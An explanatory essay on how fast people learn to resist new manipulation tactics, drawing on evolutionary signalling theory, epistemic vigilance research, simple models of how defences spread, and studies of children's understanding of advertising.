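# How Quickly People Learn to Resist New Forms of Manipulation

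## The argument that defenses against manipulation are learned

Resistance to manipulation is the ability to recognize a harmful attempt at influence and discount it. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists disagree about how much of this ability people inherit and how much they learn. Natural selection works over generations of 25 to 30 years each, while a person can learn to resist a trick in an afternoon. A new kind of fraud or propaganda could therefore keep working for centuries if people mostly inherit their resistance, but it might stop working within a few years if they mostly learn it. The speed of human learning has become a practical question because AI developers now release new models every few months, and many of these models can argue and converse at length.

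A *sender* is a party that produces a message to influence another party, the *receiver*. *Manipulation* is influence that benefits the sender, harms the receiver, and would tend to fail if the receiver understood it. A doctor who talks a patient into a useful vaccination is not manipulating the patient, because the persuasion would still work if the patient understood it. A mugger is not manipulating anyone either, because the victim understands the situation. A *tactic* is a repeatable way of influencing people, such as a letter announcing a prize that does not exist or an advertisement dressed as news.

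In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write that an audience listens to get true and relevant information, while a communicator does best to say whatever will produce the effect she wants, whether or not it is true. These aims sometimes coincide, as when parents teach their children, but often they don't. Sperber and colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mental abilities with which people judge whether a message and its source deserve belief.

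### Manipulators and mind-readers

In *Animal signals* (1984), the best-known evolutionary treatment of this conflict, the zoologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins saw animal communication as a contest between mind-reading and manipulation. Mind-reading means predicting another animal's next move from small signs. For example, a dog sees bared teeth, expects an attack and runs. But once bared teeth make rivals run, a weak dog gains by baring its teeth too, even with no intention of fighting. The receiver's attentiveness gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Receivers that see through the bluff then do better than those that flee, so resistance spreads. Senders with a more impressive display do better in turn, and over the generations the display comes to include a growl, bristling hair and a stare.

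In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) quotes the central prediction that selection will act "to increase the power of manipulators and to increase resistance to it". The biologist Hurd calls the receivers' half of the process "sales resistance". Where both parties gain from a signal, Krebs and Dawkins instead expected quiet signals that take little effort to produce, which they called conspiratorial whispers.

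Such an escalation can be uneven. Dawkins and Krebs point out in *Arms races between and within species* that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. A similar imbalance favors the petty swindler, whose living depends on a trick that costs each victim only a little.

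Krebs and Dawkins offered no formal model, so Noble built several. In the simplest, chance sets a hidden state to "high" or "low". Only the sender sees the state (whether food is nearby, say), and it decides whether to make the effort of signaling. The receiver sees only whether there is a signal and decides whether to make the effort of responding, which brings a benefit only if the state is high. Signaling evolved only when it served both parties. When it did evolve, senders used the signals that took the least effort, and no arms race began. In a second model, which allowed signals of any strength, signals took less effort the more clearly the two parties' interests agreed, which supported a weaker version of the original claim.

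Noble's receivers could opt out, which limits how far manipulation can go. Sperber, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), applies the same reasoning to people. If communication on the whole benefited senders and harmed receivers, selection would have removed listening, and talking would have disappeared with it. Manipulation can therefore persist only if communication benefits receivers on average.

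In this picture, animals keep the responses they were born with, and any change appears only in their descendants. People, however, can change how they respond to a display after one bad experience, or after hearing about someone else's.

### The argument

That difference is the starting point for an argument in three steps:

1. Whether people resist a tactic depends largely on what they know about tactics and about the sources that use them.
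2. People gain this knowledge within a lifetime and pass it on through talk, the press and schools.
3. So the speed at which a population becomes resistant to a new tactic depends on how fast people learn and communicate, and not on the length of a human generation.

The conclusion is about what sets the speed at which defenses spread, and it does not guarantee that the speed is high. A receiver who never finds out that a message was false has nothing to learn from, and a population of such receivers could stay exploitable for as long as one that could adapt only through genetic change. The conclusion also needs the qualifier "largely", because knowledge would not stop a tactic that worked even on people who understood it.

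### Does resistance depend on knowledge?

People judge trustworthiness quickly but are poor at detecting lies from behavior, according to a review by Sperber and colleagues. The review cites an experiment by Willis and Todorov, who showed participants faces for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. The two sets of trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73, so the extra time changed them rather little. Even trained observers are bad at detecting lies, including those told by three-year-olds. If people cannot sense deceit directly from a sender's look or voice, their protection has to come from what they know about the sender, the subject and the kind of offer.

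*Who Knows?*, by the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes, describes a more direct test, in which participants chose between two options after hearing an adviser's recommendation. The more they believed the adviser wanted to help rather than mislead them, the more they followed the advice. This link disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the advisers did not know which option they were recommending. Such beliefs about an adviser are part of what marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge, which is what people believe about who tries to persuade them, why, by which tactics, and how to respond.

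Young children also depend on information about the source, but that information is not enough by itself. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. In one, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. In another, a speaker was described as a liar, and only children aged four and older showed that they understood the speaker's statement was false. In the third, the speaker was described as intending to deceive the child. The ability to recognize the lie emerged at around four and kept improving through the fifth and sixth years of life.

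So a three-year-old can be warned that someone lies and still be unable to conclude that what the person just said is false. Sperber and colleagues suggest that a general gain in executive function, the set of abilities behind self-control and planning, may be part of the reason this changes at four. But information about an informant matters as soon as a child can use it, even if it comes from other people rather than the child's own experience. According to their review, by the age of three, children choosing between informants take account of what others have told them about an informant's character, which is a small example of people passing on a defense by talking.

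### Evolved vigilance and learned rules

Researchers read the evidence on children in two ways. Sperber and colleagues think it points to a set of mechanisms for vigilance that probably evolved biologically alongside human communication. They compare this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a crowded street, who trust one another enough to walk close together because each keeps a low-level watch on where the others are going. Part of vigilance is judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. The other part is checking the content. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up related beliefs, and if the sentence contradicts them, the listener must give up the new claim, the old belief or some trust in the speaker.

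Heyes considers the early years less special. In her view, most of the rules by which animals and people choose whom to learn from describe their behavior accurately but exist only in the minds of scientists. A monkey that copies females because females have recently led it to food is using ordinary associative learning, the same process by which it learns about objects. Heyes explains the selective copying of children under four or five in the same way. Older children and adults sometimes use rules they know and can state, such as "copy the boat builder with the largest fleet", and they learn these rules from other people.

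If people learn their rules for when and whom to copy, those rules should differ between societies, and Heyes cites evidence that they do. Fijians are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. People in mainland China copy others more than Britons do, and their copying depends less on how uncertain they are. A wider review, *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2020), also supports this. It reports that the rules people and other animals use in copying shift with age, experience and context, and that one individual may use several at once.

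This dispute matters less than it seems for how quickly people develop defenses. Even if Sperber and colleagues are right that every child is born with the beginnings of a mechanism that checks new claims against old beliefs, the mechanism still needs relevant beliefs to check against. Nobody is born knowing that a bank will not ask for a password by email. The mechanism can use what a person learned last week, so its protection against a new tactic depends on how current that person's knowledge is.

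Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes a version of this combination in which people evolved the ability to adjust how sure they must be before acting on a message, using experience and what their culture has taught them about how harmful each kind of mistake is. The proposal draws on signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions from uncertain evidence. Suppose a receiver thinks a message is true with probability *p*, gains *b* by acting on it if it is true, and loses *c* if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). The receiver should therefore act on any message more likely true than false when the possible loss equals the possible gain, but require a probability above 90 percent when the loss is nine times the gain.

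One of Fox's examples is an older claim that women evolved a bias toward doubting men's commitment early in courtship. Women past menopause and women with a strong interest in a committed relationship do not show the bias, as one would expect if each woman adjusts her skepticism to what she could lose by misjudging a man. An inherited bias that fades with age could explain the first finding, but it explains the second less well. Fox concedes that there is no direct evidence of how such an ability evolved.

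On Heyes's account, defenses that people teach one another can outlast their usefulness. Habits built from recent experience adjust quickly when experience changes. A taught rule can store the experience of many people, but those who hold it tend to stick with it even when they meet exceptions. A community might therefore learn within a few years to distrust a certain kind of message and then keep distrusting it long after the messages have become honest.

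### How the knowledge travels

Adults learn whom to trust partly by trusting others. Harkness (2020), reviewing a book on gullibility for the website UnHerd, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trustful participants were also the best at working out who deserved trust. Trustful people may get more practice at judging others, or good judges may trust more because it is safer for them. If practice is even part of the explanation, people who trust nobody miss the feedback that would teach them to tell an honest sender from a dishonest one.

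Few people, though, need to be cheated in person to learn. *Institutions of Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of the newspaper press, treats some newspapers as organizations that do part of the public's checking for it. The study traces a story from witness to police spokesperson, reporter, editor and editor-in-chief, with someone assessing the information along the way. A reader who trusts the paper can check one source instead of hundreds. The arrangement depends on evolved abilities, since each reporter has to judge how far to trust her own informants, but the institution is a product of culture and grew quickly. At the 1841 census, 67 percent of men and 51 percent of women in England could read and write; by the end of the century, about 97 percent of both could. Newspaper circulation in England rose from 39 million copies to 122 million between 1836 and 1854, as taxes on the press fell.

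Those 18 years are less than one human generation, which supports the claim that people can pass on knowledge of tactics faster than genes could. But they don't show what knowledge was passed on, since the same newspaper can print both a warning about a fraud and the fraudster's advertisement.

### Mercier's objection

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French national research center CNRS who coauthored *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks the arms race is the wrong starting point. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he objects that it assumes our ancestors were gullible and slowly grew more skeptical. He adds that real arms races tend to preserve the status quo, as with computer viruses and security software, whereas human communication has expanded enormously. People take in far more information from one another than any other primate does. Mercier told 80,000 Hours,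 a career-advice nonprofit, that chimpanzees generally ignore a helpful pointing finger because they have little reason to trust those they live among.

Mercier prefers a comparison with diet. Rats and people will try almost anything, so they have to judge food much more carefully than a koala, which eats only eucalyptus leaves. He argues that vigilance likewise evolved to let people accept more of what others tell them, and he calls this combination *open vigilance*. It follows that when the more recently evolved mechanisms fail, people revert to stubbornness. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that these mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe.

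Mercier's evidence includes some famous failures of manipulation. Of about 4,400 American soldiers captured in the Korean War, 23 chose to go to China, and Mercier thinks that probably none was a real convert, since they had reason to fear a court-martial at home. He also disputes experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which participants read statements about words in Hopi, such as "a ghoren is a jug", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants distracted at the crucial moment tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt afterwards. But participants could infer nothing from learning that a ghoren is not a jug. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

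If Mercier is right, most new tactics should fail from the first day, without anyone having to learn to resist them. People would more often reject true messages, such as those about vaccines, than accept false ones.

In *Book Review*, the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are not gullible by nature but argues that deception can still work. Its best examples come from Mercier's own book. As a student, Mercier gave twenty euros to a stranger who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a "con man", approached strangers in New York and Philadelphia as if he knew them and challenged them to trust him with their watches. Some handed over their watches to avoid a scene. The review also argues that if people by default reject what does not fit their views and plans, as Mercier claims, then they are credulous toward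 what does fit, and a deceiver can exploit that.

Traditions of Conflict makes the stronger case about fraud, and Mercier does about mass conversion. Default resistance should protect people from strange claims, but it protects them much less from a message that imitates something they have learned to trust, such as a doctor's business card. A sender who can choose between the two will choose the imitation. Thompson's victims raise a harder problem, because some of them may have suspected him and paid anyway. People need to know what to say, as well as what is going on, to resist a tactic that works through embarrassment.

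The review also cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that competition among shamans produces ever more elaborate performances for audiences that are not easily convinced. Krebs and Dawkins described the same kind of escalation, but shamans' performances change through imitation and invention instead of genes. Senders therefore learn too, possibly faster than their audiences.

### What to expect of a new tactic

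If resistance depends on learned and shared knowledge, a tactic that receivers have never met should work best early on, and responses to it should fall within years. The fall should appear among people who were already adults when the tactic arrived. A decline that came only as younger people replaced older ones would suggest habits fixed in childhood, or an even slower process. The *response lag* is the time from a tactic's first wide use until half of its targets recognize and discount it. It should be short where people soon discover that they were deceived and talk about it, and long where the harm is hard to see or the victims are ashamed.

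If defenses are learned, resistance should also spread through communication. Newcomers, small children and isolated people should stay easy to manipulate after their neighbors have learned to resist, which would be odd if everyone had inherited the same protection. Senders who switch to a new tactic should regain some of their lost influence. How much they regain depends on *carry-over*, the share of people protected against the old tactic who are also protected against the new one.

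Mercier's account, by contrast, predicts that tactics clashing with people's beliefs will get a weak response from the start and that this response will decline little further. Both accounts allow for early success when a tactic imitates a trusted source.

A falling response alone would not show that people have learned a defense, since people also get bored and stop looking. Better evidence would be that they can name the tactic and that they reject false offers while still accepting sound ones, an ability called *discrimination*. If they have instead learned *blanket distrust*, they avoid the fraud but also reject every honest message that resembles it.

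## How long a learned defense takes to spread

Before a population can resist a new tactic, someone has to discover the trick, and other people have to hear about it. The response lag depends mostly on how fast these two steps happen. Whether the defense survives depends on how quickly people forget what they have heard and how quickly senders move on to other tactics.

### Discovering the trick

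A simple way to model trust is as a tally of how a source's messages have turned out. Suppose a receiver begins as if the source had already sent *a* good messages and *b* bad ones. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta prior with parameters *a* and *b*. The receiver's trust, meaning the probability they give to the next message being good, is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the next *n* messages all turn out badly, trust falls to

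*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

A receiver with *a* = 19 and *b* = 1 starts with 95 percent trust. One bad outcome lowers it to about 90.5 percent and a second to about 86 percent. The stakes determine when the receiver stops acting on the messages. Under the decision rule behind Fox's proposal, someone who could lose nine times as much as they could gain stops after two bad outcomes, because trust is then below 90 percent. Someone whose possible loss equals the possible gain continues until the eighteenth, when trust has fallen to 50 percent. A fraud that risks small losses can therefore last longer than one that risks large losses, even among people who keep careful count of bad outcomes.

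All of this depends on the receiver learning how the messages turned out. If they never do, *n* stays at zero and trust stays at *a*/(*a* + *b*), however many bad messages the sender sends. If they discover only one failure in ten, the same loss of trust takes ten times as many messages. Trust can even rise if the receiver mistakes failures for successes, as when someone takes a useless cold remedy just before the cold would have ended anyway.

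People judging by behavior alone tell lies from truths only 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, so they usually have to wait for feedback. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) describes a 2002 study in which Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected. Most had found out hours, weeks or months afterward, from another person, physical evidence or a confession. Across four studies of this kind, 82 percent of the clues people reported had nothing to do with how the liar behaved. People can't recall lies they never detected, so the true delays are probably longer.

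A listener who only tallies true and false statements will also miss a sender who misleads without saying anything false. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the paper's simulations, credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, took longer but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them.

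### Discounting advisers who stand to gain

Receivers can sometimes avoid the bad outcome if they know what the sender stands to gain. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues that Sánchez and colleagues describe, observers who could only watch the senders were right about whether they were lying 51 percent of the time. Observers who also knew the senders' incentives were right 76 percent of the time, and those who knew the incentives but didn't watch the senders were right 97 percent of the time. Incentives must have predicted lying almost perfectly in this experiment, which they won't do in ordinary life. Still, watching the senders seems to have distracted people from better information.

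Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, modeled how a listener should weigh an adviser's motives. Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, then tested such a model on people. In it, an adviser cares about

λ*R*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>S</sub>,

where *R*<sub>L</sub> is what the listener gains from following the advice, *R*<sub>S</sub> is what the adviser gains, and λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish adviser to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener hears the advice and works backward to how good the recommended option probably is. A large commission is enough to explain why a selfish agent recommends a house, so the recommendation tells the buyer little about the house.

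In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated all 16 combinations. The larger the bonus, the worse they thought the card was, but the bonus lowered their opinion less when they considered the adviser benevolent. The model's average predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 or higher for all three products. However, a simpler rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence explained just as much of the variation in individual answers, about 32 percent.

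The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by having the adviser and listener both benefit. For example, the adviser and the new cardholder now split the bonus equally. Participants trusted the advice more as the bonus grew, as the model predicted, while the cruder rule predicted the opposite. So people were not simply applying a blanket distrust to anyone who gets paid.

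These participants had an easy task, though. The scenarios were imaginary and stated exactly what the adviser would earn, whereas a swindler hides the incentive. The researchers also excluded 83 people from the second experiment for not understanding that the two rewards went together. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, found that people were somewhat cautious in an online game with real advice, which influenced them less when a competitive incentive encouraged dishonesty. But Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked people to guess a rectangle's size and position from clues, and found limits to how well they reason when the clues are random or deliberately misleading. People seem to use knowledge of a sender's motives fairly well once they have it, but many will need to get it from someone else.

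### From a few people to half the population

Let *p* be the share of a population protected against a tactic. Suppose each protected person would protect *r* others a year if everyone they talked to were still unprotected. As the defense spreads, more of these conversations are with people who already know, and only a share 1 − *p* of them does any good. This gives the logistic equation

d*p*/d*t* = *rp*(1 − *p*).

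The equation is an illustration here, and the values of *r* below are assumptions, not measurements. Growth starts slowly because few people have anything to pass on, speeds up, and slows again when few are left to tell. Over *t* years the odds of being protected, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply by *e*<sup>*rt*</sup>. The odds are 1 to 99 when 1 percent are protected and 1 to 1 when half are, so getting from 1 percent to 50 percent takes

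*t* = ln(99)/*r* ≈ 4.6/*r*.

If each protected person passes the defense on once a year (*r* = 1), this takes 4.6 years. If they do so monthly (*r* = 12), it takes 4.6 months. The full response lag also includes the time before the first 1 percent find out. Starting with a hundred times fewer people, one in 10,000, only doubles the time.

The spread would take as long as a human generation only if each protected person passed on the defense about once every six years. That would be slow even for a fraud whose victims are ashamed to talk about it. If defenses don't spread within years, then, the reason is more likely to be that people are slow to discover them than that they are slow to tell each other.

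Many innovations have spread along S-shaped curves like this one. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that models in which people learn only from their own results generally fail to produce such curves, while models in which people prefer to copy certain individuals or practices consistently produce them. When he combined the two kinds of learning, the S-shape appeared only if copying predominated.

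The way the response to a manipulation falls over time can suggest how people are learning to resist it. If each person learned alone, at a constant rate, the response would fall fastest at the start, when the most people had yet to learn. A slow start followed by a faster fall suggests word of mouth. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a warning in a national newspaper could also cause a steep early fall by reaching people whose neighbors know nothing.

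### When the sender changes the tactic

Suppose senders replace the tactic every *T* years, and let *g* be the fraction of *p* that carries over from each tactic to the next. At each replacement, *p* drops to *gp*, and word of mouth starts again from that level.

While *p* is small, almost everyone who hears about the trick is hearing about it for the first time. Protection multiplies by about *e*<sup>*rT*</sup> before the next replacement and then by *g*. It can keep growing from one cycle to the next only if *ge*<sup>*rT*</sup> > 1, or equivalently

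*rT* > ln(1/*g*).

Otherwise each cycle ends with less protection than the last, and the defense dies out. If the condition holds, protection settles into a steady rhythm. To find the level, write *R* for *e*<sup>*rT*</sup>. A cycle that begins at *gp* ends at *gpR*/(1 + *gp*(*R* − 1)), and setting this equal to *p* gives

*p* = (*gR* − 1)/(*g*(*R* − 1)).

If *r* = 1 and *T* = 0.5, a new tactic arrives every six months, perhaps along with a new AI model, and *R* is about 1.65. With a carry-over of 0.8, protection settles at about 61 percent at the end of each cycle and drops to 49 percent when the next tactic appears. With a carry-over of 0.5, *gR* is only 0.82, so each cycle ends with at least 18 percent less protection than the one before, and protection falls toward zero.

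Share protected at the end of each cycle in the long run, when *r* = 1:

| New tactic every | Carry-over 0.8 | Carry-over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 0% |
| 6 months | 61% | 0% |
| 1 year | 85% | 42% |
| 2 years | 96% | 84% |

Near the threshold, small changes in timing can greatly affect long-run protection. With a carry-over of 0.8, senders who switch tactics every three months instead of every six cut it from 61 percent to 12 percent. Replacing tactics also slows the spread of protection. At the same carry-over, protection takes about ten years to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent if the tactic changes every six months, compared with 4.6 years if it never changes.

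Protection would not really fall to zero, because a few people see through each new tactic by themselves. If unprotected people do this at a rate *d*, the equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = (*d* + *rp*)(1 − *p*).

With *d* = 0.05, about one unprotected person in twenty finds out alone each year. In the case with six-month cycles and a carry-over of 0.5, protection then settles at 13 percent instead of zero. It would settle at about 5 percent if nobody talked, so talk more than doubles protection even though it could not sustain the defense without new discoveries.

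Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, point out that a tradition must persist as well as spread, and that it can fail to persist because people forget what they learned or change it after trying it out. If protected people forget at a rate *m*, and no one discovers the trick alone, the condition for survival becomes (*r* − *m*)*T* > ln(1/*g*). With *m* = 0.2, the 61 percent in the earlier example falls to 39 percent.

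### When copying stops helping

The logistic equation assumes that everyone who hears of a defense gets one that works against the current tactic, so it overstates the benefit of copying. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, examined what happens when copied information can be out of date. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, whose environment switches between two states that call for different behavior. Some snerdwumps find out the current state for themselves, at some loss of fitness, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

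In the example he graphs, a snerdwump that guesses has a fitness of 1, and one that investigates has a fitness of 1.1, after subtracting the fitness it loses by investigating. The first copier has a fitness of 1.2, because nearly everyone it could copy has investigated recently. But as copying becomes common, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Once about 56 percent of the population copies, a copier's fitness falls to 1.1, the same as an investigator's, and copying stops spreading. The population is then as fit as it was before anyone copied. If every snerdwump copied, they would all do no better than guessing.

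*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) compares this kind of copying to cheating on a test, because copiers use information without producing any. After enough people have passed on a warning, it may describe a fraud that nobody runs anymore, even though each person repeated it accurately.

Rogers counted in generations, but Boyd and Richerson note that models of cultural transmission can also describe change over much shorter periods. In one of their own models, the environment has a certain chance of changing each generation and making the old skill useless. Their formula multiplies the advantage of learning from others by the probability that no such change has happened. If skills go out of date half the time, that advantage is halved and may no longer outweigh the drawbacks of having the ability to copy. Their earlier work had found that selection favors sticking with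 copied behavior when learning alone is burdensome or error-prone and environments are "variable, but not too variable". *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* likewise describes intermediate rates of change as the important ones, since inherited behavior can keep up with slow change and copied information is out of date when change is too fast.

Rogers listed several things his model ignored, including the possibility that animals prefer to copy successful individuals or improve on what they copy. Later researchers showed that such habits can make copying beneficial. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied individuals who copy first and learn for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. They always do better than pure copiers and usually better than those who learn everything alone. The strategy remains successful unless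 the environment changes very fast, copying is very inaccurate, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone. In the simulations of *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, learners in more changeable environments came to give less weight to what others did and more to how much reward it brought.

Manipulation makes it harder to replace an outdated defense, whether by looking for a better one or by copying people who do well. People have to notice that they have been deceived before they look for a better defense. Copying is also hard because a good defense prevents losses, and others can't see a loss that never happened. Poor feedback therefore slows the discovery of a trick and also keeps people from noticing that their old defense no longer works.

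### What the model leaves out

The model uses a single value of *p* for the whole population, which assumes that everyone receives the same messages and talks to everyone else. But some people receive far more fraudulent offers than others, and isolated people may hear warnings last. If a tenth of the population receives most of the offers, how fast that tenth learns matters more than how fast the population learns on average.

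Senders also choose their targets. When 80 percent of people are protected, four in five messages sent at random are wasted. A sender who can identify the unprotected people avoids this waste, so total losses could stay high even after most people have learned to resist. Senders also have some control over *T* and *g*, because they have reason to switch tactics once fewer people respond and to pick new ones that existing defenses don't cover. In Rogers's model, the environment changes at random, but senders change tactics because people have learned, so the fixed values in the table are probably too optimistic.

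*p* also doesn't account for the harm of distrusting honest messages, because it includes everyone who rejects the fraudulent offer, whatever else they reject. Suppose one letter in a hundred of a certain kind is fraudulent, and a person throws all of them away. They lose 99 honest letters for each fraud they avoid, which is worthwhile only if the fraud would do more than 99 times as much harm as an honest letter does good. But blanket distrust also protects them from the next fraudulent letter, whatever trick it uses, so its carry-over is close to 1. The faster senders change tactics, the better blanket distrust lasts compared with the more useful ability to tell honest letters from fraudulent ones.

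## Children learning what advertising is for

The logistic model counts each person as either protected or unprotected, but people acquire protection piece by piece. This is easiest to see in children, who start with no idea what advertising is. Much advertising isn't manipulation, but a commercial for a disappointing toy may succeed only because the child mistakes it for entertainment or news.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

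The standard account of how people learn to deal with persuasion comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, the receiver, or "target", draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the product or issue. Agent knowledge is about the sender, including the sender's aims and competence. Persuasion knowledge is about which tactics exist, how they work on people, and what to do about them.

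Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of someone shopping for a car. The buyer's topic knowledge covers reliability ratings and typical prices, and agent knowledge includes knowing that the salesperson wants to make as much as possible on the sale. With persuasion knowledge, the buyer can recognize that a remark about another interested customer is a common way of hurrying people. Buyers who know little about cars have to rely more on persuasion knowledge. The salesperson also has topic and persuasion knowledge, but has knowledge about the target instead of the agent, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems explain in *The Washing Knowledge Model*.

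Suppose a car buyer has believed a salesperson who mentioned another customer, and then a friend explains the trick. The next time a salesperson does this, the buyer hears an attempt to rush the sale rather than a fact about demand for the car, and probably thinks less of the salesperson. Friestad and Wright call this the change-of-meaning principle. The buyer interprets the same words differently without having learned anything more about cars. The buyer may not walk away. The model uses "coping" for whatever targets do to pursue their own goals, which can include letting the salesperson talk in order to learn something.

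Friestad and Wright expect people to go on acquiring persuasion knowledge throughout adulthood because marketers keep introducing new tactics. They also expect this knowledge to differ between periods, so the results of an experiment on a sales technique may apply only to the years in which researchers ran it. Culture could matter too, since people who think of themselves mainly as independent individuals may focus on judging the product, while people who think of themselves mainly through their relationships may focus on judging the seller.

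If this is right, the ages at which children understand advertising could change as advertising changes. Much of the evidence is old, which is therefore a reason for caution. *The Development of Marketplace Persuasion Knowledge in Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults* (2005) reports that researchers had done little empirical work on the subject in the previous two decades.

### What children understand at different ages

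Children can pick out television commercials before they can explain them. *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008) reviews the experiments. In one from 1981, Stutts and colleagues showed children a Bugs Bunny cartoon interrupted by a commercial and asked them to keep a hand on a red square while they thought the commercial was on. Three-year-olds couldn't do it, but five- and seven-year-olds could. When Levin and colleagues had children label clips as commercials or programs, even three-year-olds did better than chance, and five-year-olds were right about 80 percent of the time.

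Young children's ability to tell commercials from programs seems to depend on how the commercials look and sound. Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus found that 90 percent of children aged five to eight could tell the two apart, but only 8 percent of the five- and six-year-olds could explain the difference. Kunkel placed a cereal commercial starring the Flintstones inside a Flintstones cartoon, and children had more trouble distinguishing the commercial from the program than when the commercial used other characters. This held for both four- and five-year-olds and seven- and eight-year-olds.

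Understanding what a commercial is for takes longer, and researchers divide it into two parts. In *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) define selling intent as the attempt to get people to buy something, and persuasive intent as the attempt to do so by changing what they believe or want. In their earlier work, children's understanding of selling intent grew from age eight, while their understanding of persuasive intent rose significantly only at about ten. Persuasive intent is harder to understand because the child has to recognize that someone else is trying to change what the child thinks.

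The best-known figures come from a study published in 2002 by Caroline Oates, Mark Blades and Barrie Gunter. According to Ali, they showed children aged six, eight and ten a cartoon containing unfamiliar commercials for confectionery, bubble gum and a fruit drink. The next day they asked open-ended questions about what the commercials were for, and sorted the answers into persuading, informing, giving viewers a break or amusing them, and not knowing. Clarke (2011) reports in *Children and commercial communications*, a review for the British advertising industry's think tank, that none of the six-year-olds, a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds mentioned persuasion. The same researchers and a colleague then held group discussions. *Children's understanding of television advertising* (2003) reports that, again, no six-year-olds could explain advertising's persuasive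 purpose, a minority of eight-year-olds could, and many ten-year-olds still could not.

Perhaps young children understand more than they can put into words. In 1980, Donohue and colleagues let children answer by pointing. They showed two- and three-year-olds a cereal commercial and asked what the character in it wanted them to do. Three quarters chose a picture of a shopping trip over one of a child watching television. Ali objects that only the shopping picture included the cereal box, so the children may just have matched it to the box in the commercial. When Macklin offered preschoolers four pictures, only 12 percent chose the shopping trip, fewer than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

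Ballard-Campbell fixed the problem in 1983 by putting the advertised toy in every picture. This time about a tenth of four-year-olds, a third of six-year-olds and four fifths of eight-year-olds pointed to the picture of the purchase. The same children did only slightly worse when they had to explain in words what commercials were for, so a lack of vocabulary can't account for much of the delay. Ali reached a similar conclusion with British and Indonesian children aged four to nine, who pointed to a model shop, garden or room to show where an advertisement was meant to send a doll. They showed no sign of understanding the advertisement's purpose before the age of seven or eight.

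Even so, the quarter of eight-year-olds in the Oates study is far below the three quarters who gave adequate verbal answers in Ballard-Campbell's. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013) credits children with understanding persuasive intent if they can explain that an advertisement is meant to make people buy the product, which Rozendaal and colleagues would call selling intent. The order in which children learn these things is therefore better established than the ages at which they learn them.

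### Learning or growing up?

These age patterns could reflect either what children have learned or how far their minds have matured. If only maturation mattered, children should reach each step at about the same age whatever advertising they had seen, but if only learning mattered, a bright four-year-old should be able to understand advertising fully after seeing enough commercials and having a parent explain them.

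*Development and Persuasion Understanding* (2015) tested whether theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and want, helps children understand advertising. It reports that elementary school children with a better-developed theory of mind understood selling intent better, even after the researchers accounted for age and language ability. Just as three-year-olds could make little use of a warning that a speaker was a liar, a child who can't yet reason about self-interested speakers can make little use of facts about advertisers. But children still have to learn those facts separately, since a child could be excellent at guessing what friends are thinking without ever having heard that companies pay for commercials.

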